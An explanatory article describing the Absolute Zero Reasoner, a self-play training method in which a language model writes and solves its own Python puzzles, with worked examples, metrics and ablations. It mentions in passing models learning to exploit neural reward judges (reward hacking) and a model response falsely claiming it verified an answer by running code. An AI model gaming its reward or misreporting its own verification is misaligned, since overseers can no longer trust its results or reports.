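# How the Absolute Zero Reasoner trains itself on problems it sets

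## What is the Absolute Zero Reasoner, and what problem was it built to solve?

The Absolute Zero Reasoner (AZR) is a method for training a language model to reason by having it practise on problems it writes itself, with no questions or answers supplied from outside. The problems are short exercises about Python programs. The model writes an exercise and then tries to solve it, and a Python interpreter runs the program to check the answer.

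Eleven researchers at Tsinghua University, the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence (BIGAI) and Pennsylvania State University developed the method. In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) use "Absolute Zero" for the general idea of training on self-set tasks, and "Absolute Zero Reasoner" for the one system they built on it. They posted the work as a preprint in May 2025 and published it later that year at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The magazine Wired covered it on 7 January 2026. The team applied the method to six existing models. Five belong to Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family and have 3, 7 or 14 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine a network's behaviour. Three of these are "Coder" variants, which Alibaba had trained further on program code. The sixth is Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, which has 8 billion parameters. All six are small compared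 with commercial systems.

### Three ways to train a model to reason

A language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and computes a probability for each possible next token (a word or part of a word). Developers first pretrain the network on an enormous body of text, adjusting its parameters so that the tokens that actually come next get high probabilities. The resulting base model has learned a lot of arithmetic, programming and general knowledge, but developers have not yet trained it to answer questions. Given a maths problem, a base model may solve it or write another problem, because in problem sheets one problem often follows another.

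The most direct way to turn this into reliable reasoning is imitation, which practitioners call supervised fine-tuning. People, or a stronger model, write out worked solutions, and training raises the probability of each token in them. Write $x$ for a question, $c^*$ for the written-out reasoning, $y^*$ for the correct answer, $D$ for the dataset that holds all three, and $\pi_\theta$ for the model with parameters $\theta$. Training then minimises

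$$L_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,c^*,\,y^*)\sim D}\big[\log \pi_\theta(c^*, y^* \mid x)\big].$$

The stars mark what has to come from outside, which here includes every line of the reasoning. The Chinese company DeepSeek-AI argued in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) that written solutions are slow to produce in bulk and carry their writers' biases, and that a model that copies human reasoning has little chance to find a better, less human route.

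Reinforcement learning drops the worked solution. The model generates its own attempt, something scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring attempts more probable and low-scoring ones less so. The score is the reward. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the reward comes from a mechanical check of the final answer, such as matching a number or running a program against tests, and the goal is to maximise

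$$J_{\text{RLVR}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y^*)\sim D,\; y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(y, y^*)\big],$$

where $y$ is the model's response and $r$ is, in the simplest case, 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The reasoning $c^*$ has dropped out of the formula. The dataset $D$ has not.

DeepSeek-AI drew 16 responses to each question, subtracted the group's average reward from each response's reward, and divided by the spread of the group's rewards. The result is the response's advantage, which sets the direction and size of the update. If only correctness counts and 4 of the 16 responses are correct, the correct ones get an advantage of about +1.7 and the wrong ones about −0.6, so training pushes the model towards whatever the four had in common. If all 16 are correct or all 16 are wrong, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing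 from the question. A question is therefore useful for this kind of training only while the model sometimes gets it right and sometimes gets it wrong.

Before 2025, developers usually put models through a round of imitation before reinforcement learning. The zero setting skips that round and applies RLVR directly to a base model. DeepSeek-AI made it prominent with DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which it trained this way from its own DeepSeek-V3-Base. The reward had two equally weighted parts, one for a correct result and one for placing the reasoning between designated tags. DeepSeek-AI didn't use neural networks as judges because it had seen models learn to exploit them in long training runs, a failure known as reward hacking. Average accuracy on the 2024 problems of AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Responses grew longer over the run, and the model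 began to check its work and try alternative approaches, although it had not been shown worked solutions that did this at this stage.

R1-Zero also mixed English and Chinese within a single response and did poorly at writing and open-ended questions. The company therefore reintroduced imitation when it trained R1-Zero's successor, DeepSeek-R1. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes that pipeline as alternating between fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, with roughly 800,000 samples in one of the fine-tuning stages. So R1-Zero is good evidence that a strong base model can improve at mathematics without worked solutions to copy, but not that a finished assistant can do without them.

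### The questions still came from people

Zhao and colleagues start from the fact that the zero setting still requires someone to assemble questions and their correct answers. Among the models they chose for comparison, SimpleRL-Zoo was trained on 8,500 mathematics questions, AceCoder on 22,000 coding problems, Open-Reasoner-Zero on 57,000 mathematics questions, and PRIME-Zero on 484,000 items across mathematics and code. Each item needs a question precise enough to have a checkable answer, the answer itself or a set of tests, and a difficulty that suits the model.

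*Absolute Zero* gives two reasons for ending this dependence on human-written questions. The first is scarcity. Good questions take expert effort to write, and developers of base models already face a shortage of high-quality human text for pretraining. The paper predicts that RLVR will face a similar shortage in the long run. The second is that in a hypothetical future where AI surpasses human intelligence, tasks that people think up might have little left to teach it.

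A modest version of the second argument, which sounds like the more speculative of the two, already holds. A question stops teaching a model once the model always gets it right, so any model that masters a fixed set of questions, superintelligent or not, needs someone or something to supply harder ones. The scarcity argument is shakier, at least for models of 3 to 14 billion parameters, the sizes tested. A set of 8,500 questions is not a great burden to assemble, and the paper cites a result in which reinforcement learning on a single human-written example almost matched training on thousands. Scarcity may well become a problem in much longer runs with much stronger models, but that is a forecast, and experiments on models of this size can't do much to confirm it.

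### The proposed answer

In Absolute Zero, a single model writes tasks as the Proposer and answers them as the Solver. A code executor (a Python environment) runs each proposed program to get the correct answer, and later checks the Solver's answer. The Solver earns a reward for answering correctly. The Proposer earns one for tasks the Solver solves only some of the time, and nothing for tasks the Solver always or never solves. Both rewards update the same set of weights so that, if training goes well, the tasks get harder as the model improves.

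The authors state the general objective without mentioning Python at all. In shorter notation, it is

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{z,\,\tau,\,x,\,y^*,\,y}\big[R_P(\tau,\pi_\theta) + \lambda\,R_S(y,y^*)\big].$$

The variable $z$ is the material that prompts a proposal. In AZR, it is a handful of earlier tasks. Given $z$, the model in its Proposer role writes a proposal $\tau$. An environment then turns the proposal into a question $x$ with a correct answer $y^*$, and the model in its Solver role produces a response $y$. Training maximises the Proposer's reward $R_P$ plus $\lambda$ times the Solver's reward $R_S$, averaged over the tasks that the model writes and its responses to them, where $\lambda$ sets how much solving counts relative to proposing.

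The Proposer's reward depends on the current model, $\pi_\theta$, as well as on the task, because whether a task is too hard depends on the model attempting it. The formula includes this reward as its first term to discourage the model from setting itself trivial questions, which could earn full marks if only the Solver's reward counted.

Unlike the two earlier objectives, this one does not contain $D$. Imitation needed questions, reasoning and answers from outside, and RLVR needed questions and answers, but Absolute Zero needs none of these. People still choose the environment, the rules for both rewards, the form a proposal may take and the starting value of $\theta$, meaning a base model already trained on a vast amount of human writing. In AZR the environment is a Python executor. The authors suggest that formal mathematics, simulators, the web or the physical world could replace it,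 but they did not try any of these.

The words "zero data" in the paper's subtitle therefore apply only to the training that follows pretraining. The authors seem to have wanted to be more precise about this. In the preprint's abstract, the model improves "without relying on any external data", but the abstract that NeurIPS lists for *Absolute Zero* replaces the last three words with "any external human or distillation data". Distillation data is text that a stronger model has produced for a weaker one to learn from. The newer wording is more accurate, since the code executor does feed outside information into the training. Three sentences later, though, the published abstract still describes AZR as "trained entirely without external data".

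### Earlier systems that set their own tasks

The idea of a machine that invents its own exercises is much older than language models. Between 1997 and 2002, Jürgen Schmidhuber, a computer scientist in Lugano, worked on a system of two opposing modules, the "left brain" and the "right brain". Either module could propose a small program as an experiment and bet on its result. If the other module accepted the bet, the system ran the program, and the loser gave the winner some of its reward. Each module therefore gained by finding programs whose results it could predict and its opponent could not. AZR also checks answers by running code.

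*POWERPLAY* (Schmidhuber, 2011) turned this line of work into a general scheme. PowerPlay searches over pairs of a new task and a modification to the current problem solver. It accepts the first pair it finds where the old solver cannot do the new task, but the modified solver can do it and every task learned before. Because the pairs that are quickest to find come first, the search favours the simplest task the solver cannot yet do. Copying an input to the output may qualify at the very start, but only until the solver can do it. The requirement to retain earlier tasks guarantees that the solver never forgets a skill. AZR has no such guarantee, because every update changes the weights that all its skills share.

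Schmidhuber left open the large question of when practice on self-set tasks speeds up work on tasks that come from outside. AZR's benchmark results bear on this question, since AZR trained on Python exercises it set itself and was then tested on mathematics and coding problems that people had written. In the 2011 paper, he also warns against releasing a general version of PowerPlay in an uncontrolled setting, such as a network of computers on the internet.

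AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that reached superhuman strength at Go, chess and shogi in 2017, is the best-known case of self-play and the obvious precedent for learning without human examples. It began with the rules and played against itself, so its opponent improved whenever it did. It did not need to invent tasks, because the rules of a game like Go never change and define both the goal and the winner. Reasoning in general has no single fixed game, so a system that learns to reason through self-play must also generate its own problems.

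Sainbayar Sukhbaatar and colleagues had already combined task-setting and self-play in *Intrinsic Motivation and Automatic Curricula via Asymmetric Self-Play* (2017). One agent, Alice, proposes a task and another, Bob, carries it out, so the pair build a curriculum without human planning. A later robotics paper, *Unsupervised Skill Discovery for Robotic Manipulation through Automatic Task Generation* (2024), describes the common version. Alice acts in an environment for a while, and the state it ends up in becomes the goal. The environment resets, and Bob has to reach that state from the same starting point. Every goal is reachable because Alice has just reached it. AZR similarly runs each program before posing the question, which ensures that a correct answer exists.

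The two methods differ in their rewards. Bob earns reward for reaching goals, and Alice earns reward for goals that Bob fails to reach, which gives Alice an incentive to set goals far beyond Bob's ability. Researchers can limit this by adding a penalty for undesirable goals, often one designed by hand. In AZR, the limit is built into the Proposer's reward, because the Proposer earns nothing for a task that the Solver never solves.

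Given this earlier work, the Absolute Zero paper makes three specific claims to novelty. It claims to extend the zero setting to one with no outside questions or answers, to be the first to use self-play to draw out long written reasoning in a language model, and to be the first to pose the tasks as Python puzzles about a program, its input and its output. It does not claim to have invented the loop of proposing and solving problems. Gabriel Poesia and colleagues had built one in 2024 with Minimo, which trains one agent to make conjectures in formal mathematics and another to prove them. AZR's main addition is the use of ordinary Python, which base models have already seen in great quantity and which a computer can check by running it.

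## What kinds of tasks does the model set itself?

Every AZR task starts as a triplet $(p, i, o)$ of a Python program $p$, an input $i$, and the output $o = p(i)$. AZR turns the triplet into a question by hiding one of the three from the Solver. A deduction task hides the output, an abduction task hides the input, and an induction task hides the program. The project page, *AZR Proposed Programs*, matches deduction with the skill of tracing a program as it runs, abduction with working backwards from a result, and induction with finding the pattern behind a set of examples.

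### One program, three tasks

One of the programs in *Absolute Zero* searches a list for pairs of numbers that multiply to a given target. With shorter variable names, it reads:

```python
def f(nums, target):
    pairs = []
    for a in range(len(nums)):
        for b in range(a + 1, len(nums)):
            if nums[a] * nums[b] == target:
                pairs.append((nums[a], nums[b]))
    return pairs
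```

Given the list `[2, 3, 5, 7, 10]` and the target 10, the function returns `[(2, 5)]`, because 2 and 5 are the only two numbers in the list whose product is 10. The paper uses the function for a deduction task, but it could also be used for abduction or induction.

For a deduction task, the Proposer writes a program and one input, with six earlier triplets in the prompt as examples. The code executor runs the program to get the output. The Solver then sees the program and its input, a list and a target, and must return `[(2, 5)]` by working through the program in writing. In the response printed in the paper, the model multiplies all ten possible pairs in order and keeps the one that matches the target. Partway through, it switches to Chinese to note that the inner loop avoids counting a pair twice. DeepSeek-AI saw the same mixing of languages in R1-Zero.

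For an abduction task, the Proposer again writes a program and one input, under a slightly different prompt. The Solver is given the program and the output `[(2, 5)]`, and must supply an input that produces it. The original list and target would work, as would `[2, 5]` with the target 10, because the code executor accepts any input that leads to the right output. For this program, abduction is the easier task, since the Solver can write down a two-number list without tracing the loops. It would be much harder for a program that scrambles its input thoroughly. Philosophers usually use "abduction" to mean inference to the best explanation of some evidence, but AZR uses the term more loosely and gives full credit for any explanation that works.

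Induction tasks begin differently, because the Proposer doesn't write a new program. It receives one from the stored deduction and abduction tasks, and writes ten inputs for it along with a short message to the Solver. The code executor computes the ten outputs. The Solver sees the message and the first five input-output pairs, and must write a program that gives the right output on all ten. For the product-finding program, three of the visible pairs might be:

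- `[2, 3, 5, 7, 10], 10` gives `[(2, 5)]`
- `[1, 2, 3, 6], 6` gives `[(1, 6), (2, 3)]`
- `[4, 5], 9` gives `[]`

The Absolute Zero Reasoner hides half of the input-output pairs from the Solver to discourage it from hard-coding answers. A chain of `if` statements that matches each visible input and returns the listed output would pass the visible examples but fail the hidden ones.

### The message, and other hints

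Hidden pairs don't change the fact that infinitely many programs fit any finite set of examples. All three examples above also fit a program that ignores the target and looks for pairs whose product is the largest number in the list. A fourth example, `[2, 3, 4]` with the target 6, would rule that program out, but others would remain. The Solver could reason perfectly and still choose a rule that differs from the original on a hidden pair. The message is meant to make this less likely by narrowing the choice of rules.

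The only constraint on the message is an instruction in the prompt not to include the program itself. In practice, the message can reveal almost nothing or almost everything about the program, and the paper includes an example of each.

In the first, the program replaces each number in a list according to a fixed table (0 becomes 2, 1 becomes 3, 2 becomes 1, 3 becomes 0 and 4 stays 4) and adds up the results. The message mentions only that the function turns a list of integers into a single integer, and invites the Solver to work out the rule. The five visible pairs make this a fair puzzle. Suppose the Solver guesses that the program swaps each number $k$ for some fixed value $r_k$ and sums. The examples then give

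$$r_0 = 2,\quad r_1+r_2+r_3 = 4,\quad r_4+r_1 = 7,\quad r_2+r_1+r_0 = 6,\quad r_3+r_0+r_2+r_4 = 7,$$

which is five equations in five unknowns, and the only solution is the original table. The Proposer's written plan talks about including different sets of numbers and doesn't mention equations, so the neat fit may be luck. Still, a Solver that gets this right has inferred a rule from evidence.

The second example is a different kind of exercise, because the Solver only has to translate an English specification into a few lines of Python. The program sorts a list of $n$ numbers, multiplies the element at position $i$ by $n - i$, and returns the total. The message describes every step, including the multiplier. The five visible examples add very little, since three of them are the numbers 1 to 4 in different orders, which all give 20.

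The printed response shows this. The model gets the multipliers wrong when working through the examples by hand, suggests that the given outputs may contain an error, and lists "corrected" outputs of 13 and 0 for the last two inputs, where the true values are 17 and 5. But the program it submits is correct, and its central line follows the message exactly. The code executor runs only the submitted program, so the model isn't penalized for mistakes in the reasoning that precedes it.

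*Absolute Zero* does not report how many messages resemble the first example and how many resemble the second. If most resemble the second, the Solver is mostly practising ordinary coding from a description, which may well be useful but is not "induction" in the sense of generalising from examples.

Deduction and abduction tasks have no message, but their programs can carry comments, notes in the code that Python ignores. In early runs, the researchers noticed comments that spelled out what a function was doing. They tried deleting all comments to make the tasks harder, and performance dropped significantly. Their explanation is that the Proposer could pass hints only through comments, and that hints make some otherwise impossible tasks solvable.

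The researchers also found programs with variables defined outside the main function that could leak the answer. Removing these variables also lowered performance on the self-set tasks, possibly because the Proposer was then rewarded for a program that the clean-up had altered. The researchers left the variables in and suggested that the Solver may learn something from reasoning towards an answer even when the code reveals it. The code in a task can therefore be a poor guide to how much work the Solver had to do.

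### What the prompts ask for and what the model writes

The model's prompts constrain the style of the tasks it sets. The deduction and abduction prompts describe the exercise as an "I.Q. test" for a "test subject" and ask for code that demands "deep algorithmic reasoning". The program should require state tracking, meaning that the Solver has to follow values as they change over several steps. The prompts also suggest data structures such as trees, heaps, stacks, queues and graphs, and techniques such as recursion, backtracking and dynamic programming (solving a large problem by storing the answers to smaller ones).

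The remaining instructions keep the tasks checkable and varied. The program must take at least one input, return a value and finish within ten seconds. It must not use randomness, dates, files, printing or anything else outside itself, and it must differ from the six examples in the prompt. The model has to write a plan before writing any code. For induction, the inputs should differ from one another and cover the program's behaviour well, and the inputs and message together should be challenging but not impossible.

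Two lines in the printed prompts appear to be swapped. The abduction prompt lists how hard it is to predict the output as a criterion, and the deduction prompt lists how hard it is to predict the input. The error probably did little harm, since the opening paragraph of each prompt describes the task correctly and the Proposer's reward depends on how the Solver performs on the actual question.

The resulting programs include string manipulation, dynamic programming and a few practical calculations, such as finding the area of a triangle from its three sides with Heron's formula. One program looks for a run of consecutive numbers that adds up to a target. Another finds the longest stretch of a list that contains at most $k$ distinct values, a standard programming interview question. This is roughly what one would expect from a model trained on a lot of Python and just given a list of textbook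 techniques. The paper's examples are competent variations on familiar exercises, and none looks like a new kind of problem.

A task can differ greatly from its description, as in an abduction proposal about "matrix reconstruction." The plan describes an intelligent problem in which the Solver must recover a matrix from a jumbled list of elements. The program fills a square grid in a zigzag, column by column, then reads the grid as a list. Its comments mention a further transformation that might test for prime numbers, but the code leaves every value unchanged.

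More importantly, the program uses only the length of the jumbled list, never its elements. The printed output contains 16 numbers, and working back through the formulas shows that the input must have had 20 elements, so a list of 20 zeros would be a correct answer. The task still has some value because finding the number 20 takes some algebra, but it is a different and smaller puzzle than the one the model set out to write.

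### Did the tasks become harder and more varied?

The authors tracked four properties of the proposed programs over a training run that started from a base model. Two are measures of complexity, one compares each program with the examples in its prompt, and one concerns the variety of answers. All four rose, although none of them entered the reward. (The authors tried separate runs that did reward such properties, and saw no significant difference in performance.)

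The prompt's wording stayed the same throughout, so it can't explain the rise in complexity by itself. The paper attributes the rise to the Proposer's reward, which is higher for tasks that the Solver often fails. The six examples in each prompt may also contribute. They come from a growing store of past tasks, so once more complicated programs enter the store, later prompts contain more complicated examples to build on. The measurements don't distinguish between these two explanations.

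**Complexity.** The first measure is cognitive complexity, an estimate of how hard code is for a person to follow, computed with the ComplexiPy software package. Each loop or branch adds one point, plus another for every loop or branch it sits inside. The product-finding program scores 6: one for the outer loop, two for the inner loop and three for the `if` inside both.

The second measure is Halstead's, which counts symbols. *Enhancing LLM-Based Code Generation with Complexity Metrics* (2025) defines a program's volume as $V = N \log_2 n$, where $N$ is the total number of operators and operands and $n$ is the number of different ones. The line `c = a + b` has five symbols, all different, and a volume of about 11.6. Adding the line `d = a + b` more than doubles the volume, to about 25.8, although the second line is no harder than the first.

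Some evidence suggests that measures of this kind track difficulty for language models. In *Complexity-Aware Evaluation of LLM Comprehension*, Esfahani, Kahani and Ajila (2026) asked two code models to predict what 300 Python functions return, as a deduction task does. They sorted the functions into three bands, mainly by the number of independent paths through the code (cyclomatic complexity) and the depth of nesting. DeepSeek-Coder-V2 got 93.5% right in the lowest band and 52.8% in the highest. CodeLlama, a smaller model, fell from 87.0% to 47.2%.

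The drop is large, but the bands differ in more than complexity. All of the high-complexity functions and none of the low-complexity ones came from LeetCode and BigCodeBench-Hard, two collections of demanding problems, so they might be harder for other reasons. The researchers also told the models to answer without written reasoning, whereas AZR's Solver reasons at length before it answers.

Some of the rise in AZR's two measures could simply mean that the model wrote longer programs. *Not All Code Is Equal* (2026) notes that cyclomatic complexity tends to increase with code length, so it also counts logical lines to separate structure from size. The AZR paper mentions no such correction. Esfahani and colleagues themselves cite work arguing that traditional measures may miss what makes code hard for language models once code length is held constant.

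Both measures also describe the text of a program, while a deduction task depends on what happens when the program runs. A deeply nested block adds to the score even if it never runs on the given input, and a two-line loop can run a thousand times. *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics* (2025) gives a clear example of code that looks much more complex without taking many more steps to run. Its dataset includes programs from a fuzzer, a tool that generates random code for testing. The typical fuzzer program was much more complex than human-written code on every measure except the number of steps it took to run and the number of times it assigned a value to a variable.

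A more direct test is to give the tasks to a model and count its failures. Chae, Alam and Rastogi (2025), who worked independently of the AZR team, did this in *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning*. They took 800 deduction questions from different points in a training run. Two fixed models, a 7-billion-parameter AZR model and the Coder model it started from, each answered every question eight times. The models solved questions from later in training less often. Because neither model changed during the test, the difference must lie in the questions. This is much better evidence of rising difficulty than the complexity scores, although it covers only deduction. A question can also be hard for an uninteresting reason, such as a long chain of arithmetic.

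The **edit distance** between two programs is the amount of change needed to turn one program's abstract syntax tree into the other's. An abstract syntax tree is a diagram of the code's structure that leaves out spacing and comments. For each new program, the distance is averaged over the example programs in the Proposer's prompt. A higher average means that the new program's structure differs more from the examples.

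This distance measures how a program is written, not what it does. In the product-finding program, changing `*` to `+` alters one node of the tree but creates a new task, finding pairs with a given sum. Replacing the two loops with a library function that lists all pairs would change much of the tree and leave the task the same. Larger trees also tend to need more edits, so the distance may rise with program length. The comparison covers only the examples in the prompt, so a program could score well even if it closely resembles hundreds of others in the store.

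Later researchers have found the same problem in other systems that write their own questions. *Preventing Curriculum Collapse in Self-Evolving Reasoning Systems* (2026) credits a method called R-Diverse with formalising the "diversity illusion", in which questions look different on the surface but repeat the same meaning. AZR's edit distance could not reveal this repetition.

The project page also has a map of all the proposed programs. A separate neural network turned each program into a list of numbers that reflects its content, and a second step reduced these lists to two dimensions. Such a map can place programs that do similar jobs near one another even when their code differs. It is useful for browsing, but the reduction distorts distances, and the spread of the dots doesn't measure variety.

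The last measure, **answer diversity**, is $1 - p(\text{answer})$, where $p(\text{answer})$ is the share of all past answers that equal the new one. If 300 of the first 1,000 answers were `True`, another `True` scores 0.7, while an answer that has come up only once scores 0.999. A rise in the average shows that the model has moved away from tasks with a few common answers, which the Solver could do well on by guessing.

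The measure shows little else, because programs that return long lists almost always produce an answer that has not occurred before, even if they all do the same thing to slightly different inputs. One program run on a thousand inputs could bring the average close to 1.

Each induction task produces two programs for the same job: the one the Proposer originally wrote for a deduction or abduction task, and the one the Solver writes to match it. The Proposer's programs scored higher on cognitive complexity, by 0.27 on average. *Absolute Zero: Reinforced Self-play Reasoning with Zero Data* concludes that the Proposer often makes code look more convoluted than necessary, and that the Solver tends to write more efficient versions.

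The direction of the gap is plausible, since the Proposer is instructed to make its tasks difficult and the Solver is instructed only to write a program that fits. But a gap of 0.27 is small. One extra `if` outside any loop adds a whole point, so the gap amounts to roughly one such addition in every four programs. The Solver's programs can also contain unnecessary steps. In one induction answer from the 14-billion-parameter Coder model, two of the seven steps don't affect the result. One computes a sum that the program never uses, and the other reverses a list whose elements are then multiplied together.

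### How the model solves each type

In deduction tasks, the model goes through the code line by line and writes down the values as they change, which is the kind of state tracking the authors hoped to see. For the program that finds the longest stretch with at most $k$ distinct values, it records the start of the stretch, its length and a tally of the values in it at every step, and gets the correct answer, 4.

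A correct answer doesn't guarantee that the tracing was correct, though. The paper also includes a response from the model trained from Llama-3.1-8B as an example of the same skill. The program checks whether the word "cookie" starts with "code". The response contains a variable value, "codecandide", that appears nowhere in the code, and describes the comparison as briefly succeeding, but it still gives the right output, `False`. With only two possible outputs, a guess would be right half the time.

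Abduction looks more like search. The model proposes an input, works out what the program would return, and tries again if that differs from the required output. In one example, the program takes a list of numbers and a target, computes the running totals, and looks for two totals that differ by the target. It returns the earlier one, and the Solver has to find an input that makes it return 1. The model begins with `[1, 2]` and the target 1, which fails. After several more failures, it writes that no simple example seems to work and moves on to `[2, -1, 1]`, whose running totals are 2, 1 and 2. The last two differ by 1 and the earlier of them is 1, so the answer is correct even though it differs from the Proposer's input.

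The search was not very systematic. According to the model's description of the program, `[1, 1]` with the target 1 would also have worked, because the running totals are 1 and 2. But the model did check each attempt and reject the ones that failed, a habit that is useful well beyond this task.

The researchers wrote two puzzles themselves to test how far the abduction format could be extended. For Sudoku, they wrote a program that takes a completed grid and blanks out 51 cells. The program's output is the puzzle, so finding the input means solving it. AZR-Coder-14B returned a correct grid. The other puzzle was the sum-product game, in which the solver must identify two numbers from what two people can deduce about the numbers' sum and product. The model correctly answered 4 and 13.

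Both are poor tests of reasoning because the model may have remembered the answers. The Sudoku solution is the grid that illustrates the puzzle on Wikipedia, and 4 and 13 is the answer to a well-known riddle. The second response also includes a claim to have confirmed the answer by "running the code", which the model had no means of doing.

For induction, the model drafts a program and checks it against the visible examples. It often writes numbered steps as comments in its final code, alternating between plan and program. The paper compares this to ReAct, a prompting method in which a model alternates between reasoning and acting, and notes that DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a much larger model for formal mathematics, does something similar.

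Response length also depends on the task type. In the run that started from the 7-billion-parameter base model, induction produced the longest responses, and the Solver generally wrote more than the Proposer. Responses grew longer during training for all three types, most of all for abduction. The paper attributes this to trial and error, since every rejected guess adds text.

Harder tasks could account for part of the growth, because the model faced different questions at the end of the run than at the start. Chae and colleagues gave the same questions to an AZR model and an untrained Coder model, and the AZR model lengthened its responses on the harder questions by more than the Coder model did. At least for deduction, then, training seems to have changed how the model adjusts the length of its responses to difficulty, and not only which questions it gets.

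### Does the model need all three types?

To find out what each task type contributes, the authors retrained the 7-billion-parameter base model with some types removed. They tested every version on three coding and six mathematics benchmarks. The overall score is the mean of the coding average and the mathematics average.

| Task types in training | Coding | Mathematics | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
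| None (base model) | 52.0 | 27.5 | 39.8 |
| Deduction only | 54.6 | 32.0 | 43.3 |
| Deduction and abduction | 54.2 | 33.3 | 43.8 |
| Deduction, abduction and induction | 55.2 | 38.4 | 46.8 |

Training on deduction alone produces 3.5 points of the full 7.0-point gain. Adding induction to the other two task types brings another 3.0 points, nearly all of them in mathematics. This is a little surprising, because induction is the only type that requires the model to submit a program, so one might have expected it to help most with coding.

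The paper concludes from these results that each type makes a distinct and essential contribution. The evidence for this is reasonable for induction but weak for abduction. Adding abduction to deduction raised the overall score by only 0.5 points and slightly lowered the coding score. Two of the mathematics benchmarks are AIME exams with 30 problems each, and a single AIME problem changes the overall score by almost 0.3 points, so a difference of two problems would account for the whole gain.

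"Absolute Zero" also didn't test induction without abduction, which would have been the most informative comparison. Abduction might matter more when the model also trains on induction, partly because it supplies some of the programs that induction tasks use. And if the removed tasks weren't replaced with tasks of the remaining types in each training batch, the reduced versions also practised on fewer tasks, which would exaggerate the benefit of variety.

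"Absolute Zero" also tested a fourth type of task, in which the Proposer writes a program that crashes and the Solver predicts which kind of error Python will report. The idea was sensible because error messages carry a lot of information about how people expect code to behave. But adding this type to the other three made no noticeable difference to the benchmark results and required more computation, so the final system doesn't include it.

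## What happens in one round of training?

A full AZR training run has 500 rounds, each of which consists of proposing tasks, solving tasks and updating the weights. *Absolute Zero* gives the procedure as Algorithm 1, which includes one step before the first round because the Proposer works from past tasks and there are none at the start.

### Filling the task buffers

AZR keeps past tasks in three buffers, one for each task type. To fill them, the researchers give the base model the same prompts that the Proposer will use later, and keep the valid triplets it writes. Each prompt includes up to six of the triplets the model has written so far. The model has written none before the first prompt, so the researchers supply one triplet, whose program returns its input unchanged.

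This identity function is the only triplet anyone gives the model, and the authors report that a base model can start without it. They included it to show that the buffers could also start from an existing set of problems, and in a side experiment they tried starting from LeetCode problems.

Seeding stops at 256 triplets, four times the batch size of 64. The deduction and abduction buffers both start with these triplets, since the two task types use the same kind. For induction, the model takes programs from the triplets and writes inputs and a message for each, until that buffer also holds 256 tasks. The weights don't change during seeding, so the first round starts with puzzles the base model could already write. Different base models will therefore start with different buffers, even though seeding begins with the identity function for all of them.

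The researchers remove comments and global variables from the seed programs but leave all later programs as the model wrote them. Comments, which can contain hints, therefore enter the buffers only after training begins.

### Writing tasks and storing them

Each round starts with 64 proposals of each type, 192 in all. For a deduction or abduction task, the training program picks six example triplets uniformly at random from that type's buffer. The model then writes a program and an input, and the code executor validates them.

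For an induction task, the training program picks the starting program from the deduction and abduction buffers combined. If any of the model's ten inputs fails to give a valid output, the whole task is invalid.

The buffers supply examples for proposing deduction and abduction tasks, and programs for proposing induction tasks. When fewer than 64 proposals of a type are valid, the training program also uses the buffers to fill the gap with old tasks of the same type. Stored induction tasks are reused only to fill these gaps and never appear as examples in a prompt.

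The examples seem to matter. When the researchers replaced them with a fixed prompt for deduction and abduction, the 7-billion-parameter base model's final average was 33.1 instead of 38.4 in mathematics, and 54.4 instead of 55.2 in coding. They suggest that changing examples lead to more varied tasks and better coverage. Solving nine or ten more problems across the two 30-problem AIME exams would raise the mathematics average by about as much, so this gap is harder to put down to luck than the small difference that abduction tasks made. But the table gives a single score for each version, and it doesn't test whether variety explains the gap.

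Every valid task goes into its buffer, whatever reward it earned. Programs that the Solver gets right always, half the time, or never are then equally likely to turn up as examples.

AZR stores tasks in its buffer regardless of their reward, and it doesn't pick high-reward tasks more often. The reward can therefore improve the tasks only by changing the model's weights. Favoring high-reward tasks would add a second way to improve them, because later prompts would show the model its best work. But there are reasons to store everything. A task's difficulty depends on the model attempting it, so a task that is impossible in round 20 may be useful in round 200. A filter would also rely on a rough estimate of difficulty, made from eight attempts.

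Picking examples uniformly also makes the prompts change slowly. If every proposal is valid, a buffer holds $256 + 64t$ tasks after $t$ rounds. After round 100 it holds 6,656, about 1% of them from the latest round. So if the Proposer learns to write harder programs, its prompts will still show mostly older, easier ones for a long time. This makes it less likely, though still possible, that complicated examples drove much of the rise in complexity described earlier.

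The buffers may also stop growing partway through a run. The list of training settings includes a maximum of 16,384 programs but no explanation of what happens at the limit. If the limit applies to each buffer separately, a model whose proposals were all valid would reach it after 252 rounds, about halfway through the run.

### Solving, and the cost of measuring difficulty

The Solver now receives 64 tasks of each type. These include all the valid new ones, and tasks from earlier rounds fill any remaining places. For example, if 50 of the 64 deduction proposals were valid, the other 14 deduction tasks come from earlier rounds. The stated purpose of filling the batch is to keep training stable.

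Filler also makes the model repeat old tasks, but only as a side effect. The Solver sees the most old tasks when the Proposer writes few valid programs, and hardly any once the Proposer writes them reliably. Otherwise, AZR relies on new tasks to keep exercising the skills it learned from old ones.

Each of the 192 tasks gets one answer that counts towards training. These answers and the 192 proposals make up a training batch of $64 \times 3 \times 2 = 384$ responses.

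To measure how hard the model's new tasks are, the Solver attempts each valid one eight times, and the share of correct attempts is the task's solve rate. If all 192 proposals are valid, this takes $192 \times 8 = 1{,}536$ further attempts, which means four out of every five responses the model generates in that round serve only to measure difficulty. The paper doesn't state this total or this share, but both follow from its settings. Over 500 rounds, the measurements could add up to 768,000 attempts, compared with 192,000 responses in the training batches.

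These extra attempts don't fit in a batch of 384, although they answer valid questions and the code executor has already marked them. The paper doesn't explain why they are left out. Including them would add computation to each update, since training on a response takes much more computation than generating it, and the Solver's data would far outnumber the Proposer's.

The whole run is still small by industry standards. The researchers used A800 chips, a version of Nvidia's A100 made for the Chinese market. Wingard, in *reproducing absolute zero*, reports that the 7-billion-parameter run took about 60 hours on four of them, or about 240 chip-hours. If the run lasted the full 500 rounds, each round took a little over seven minutes. Each prompt could be up to 6,144 tokens long and each response up to 8,096.

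### Scoring the responses

Once the code executor has checked everything, each of the 384 responses gets a score:

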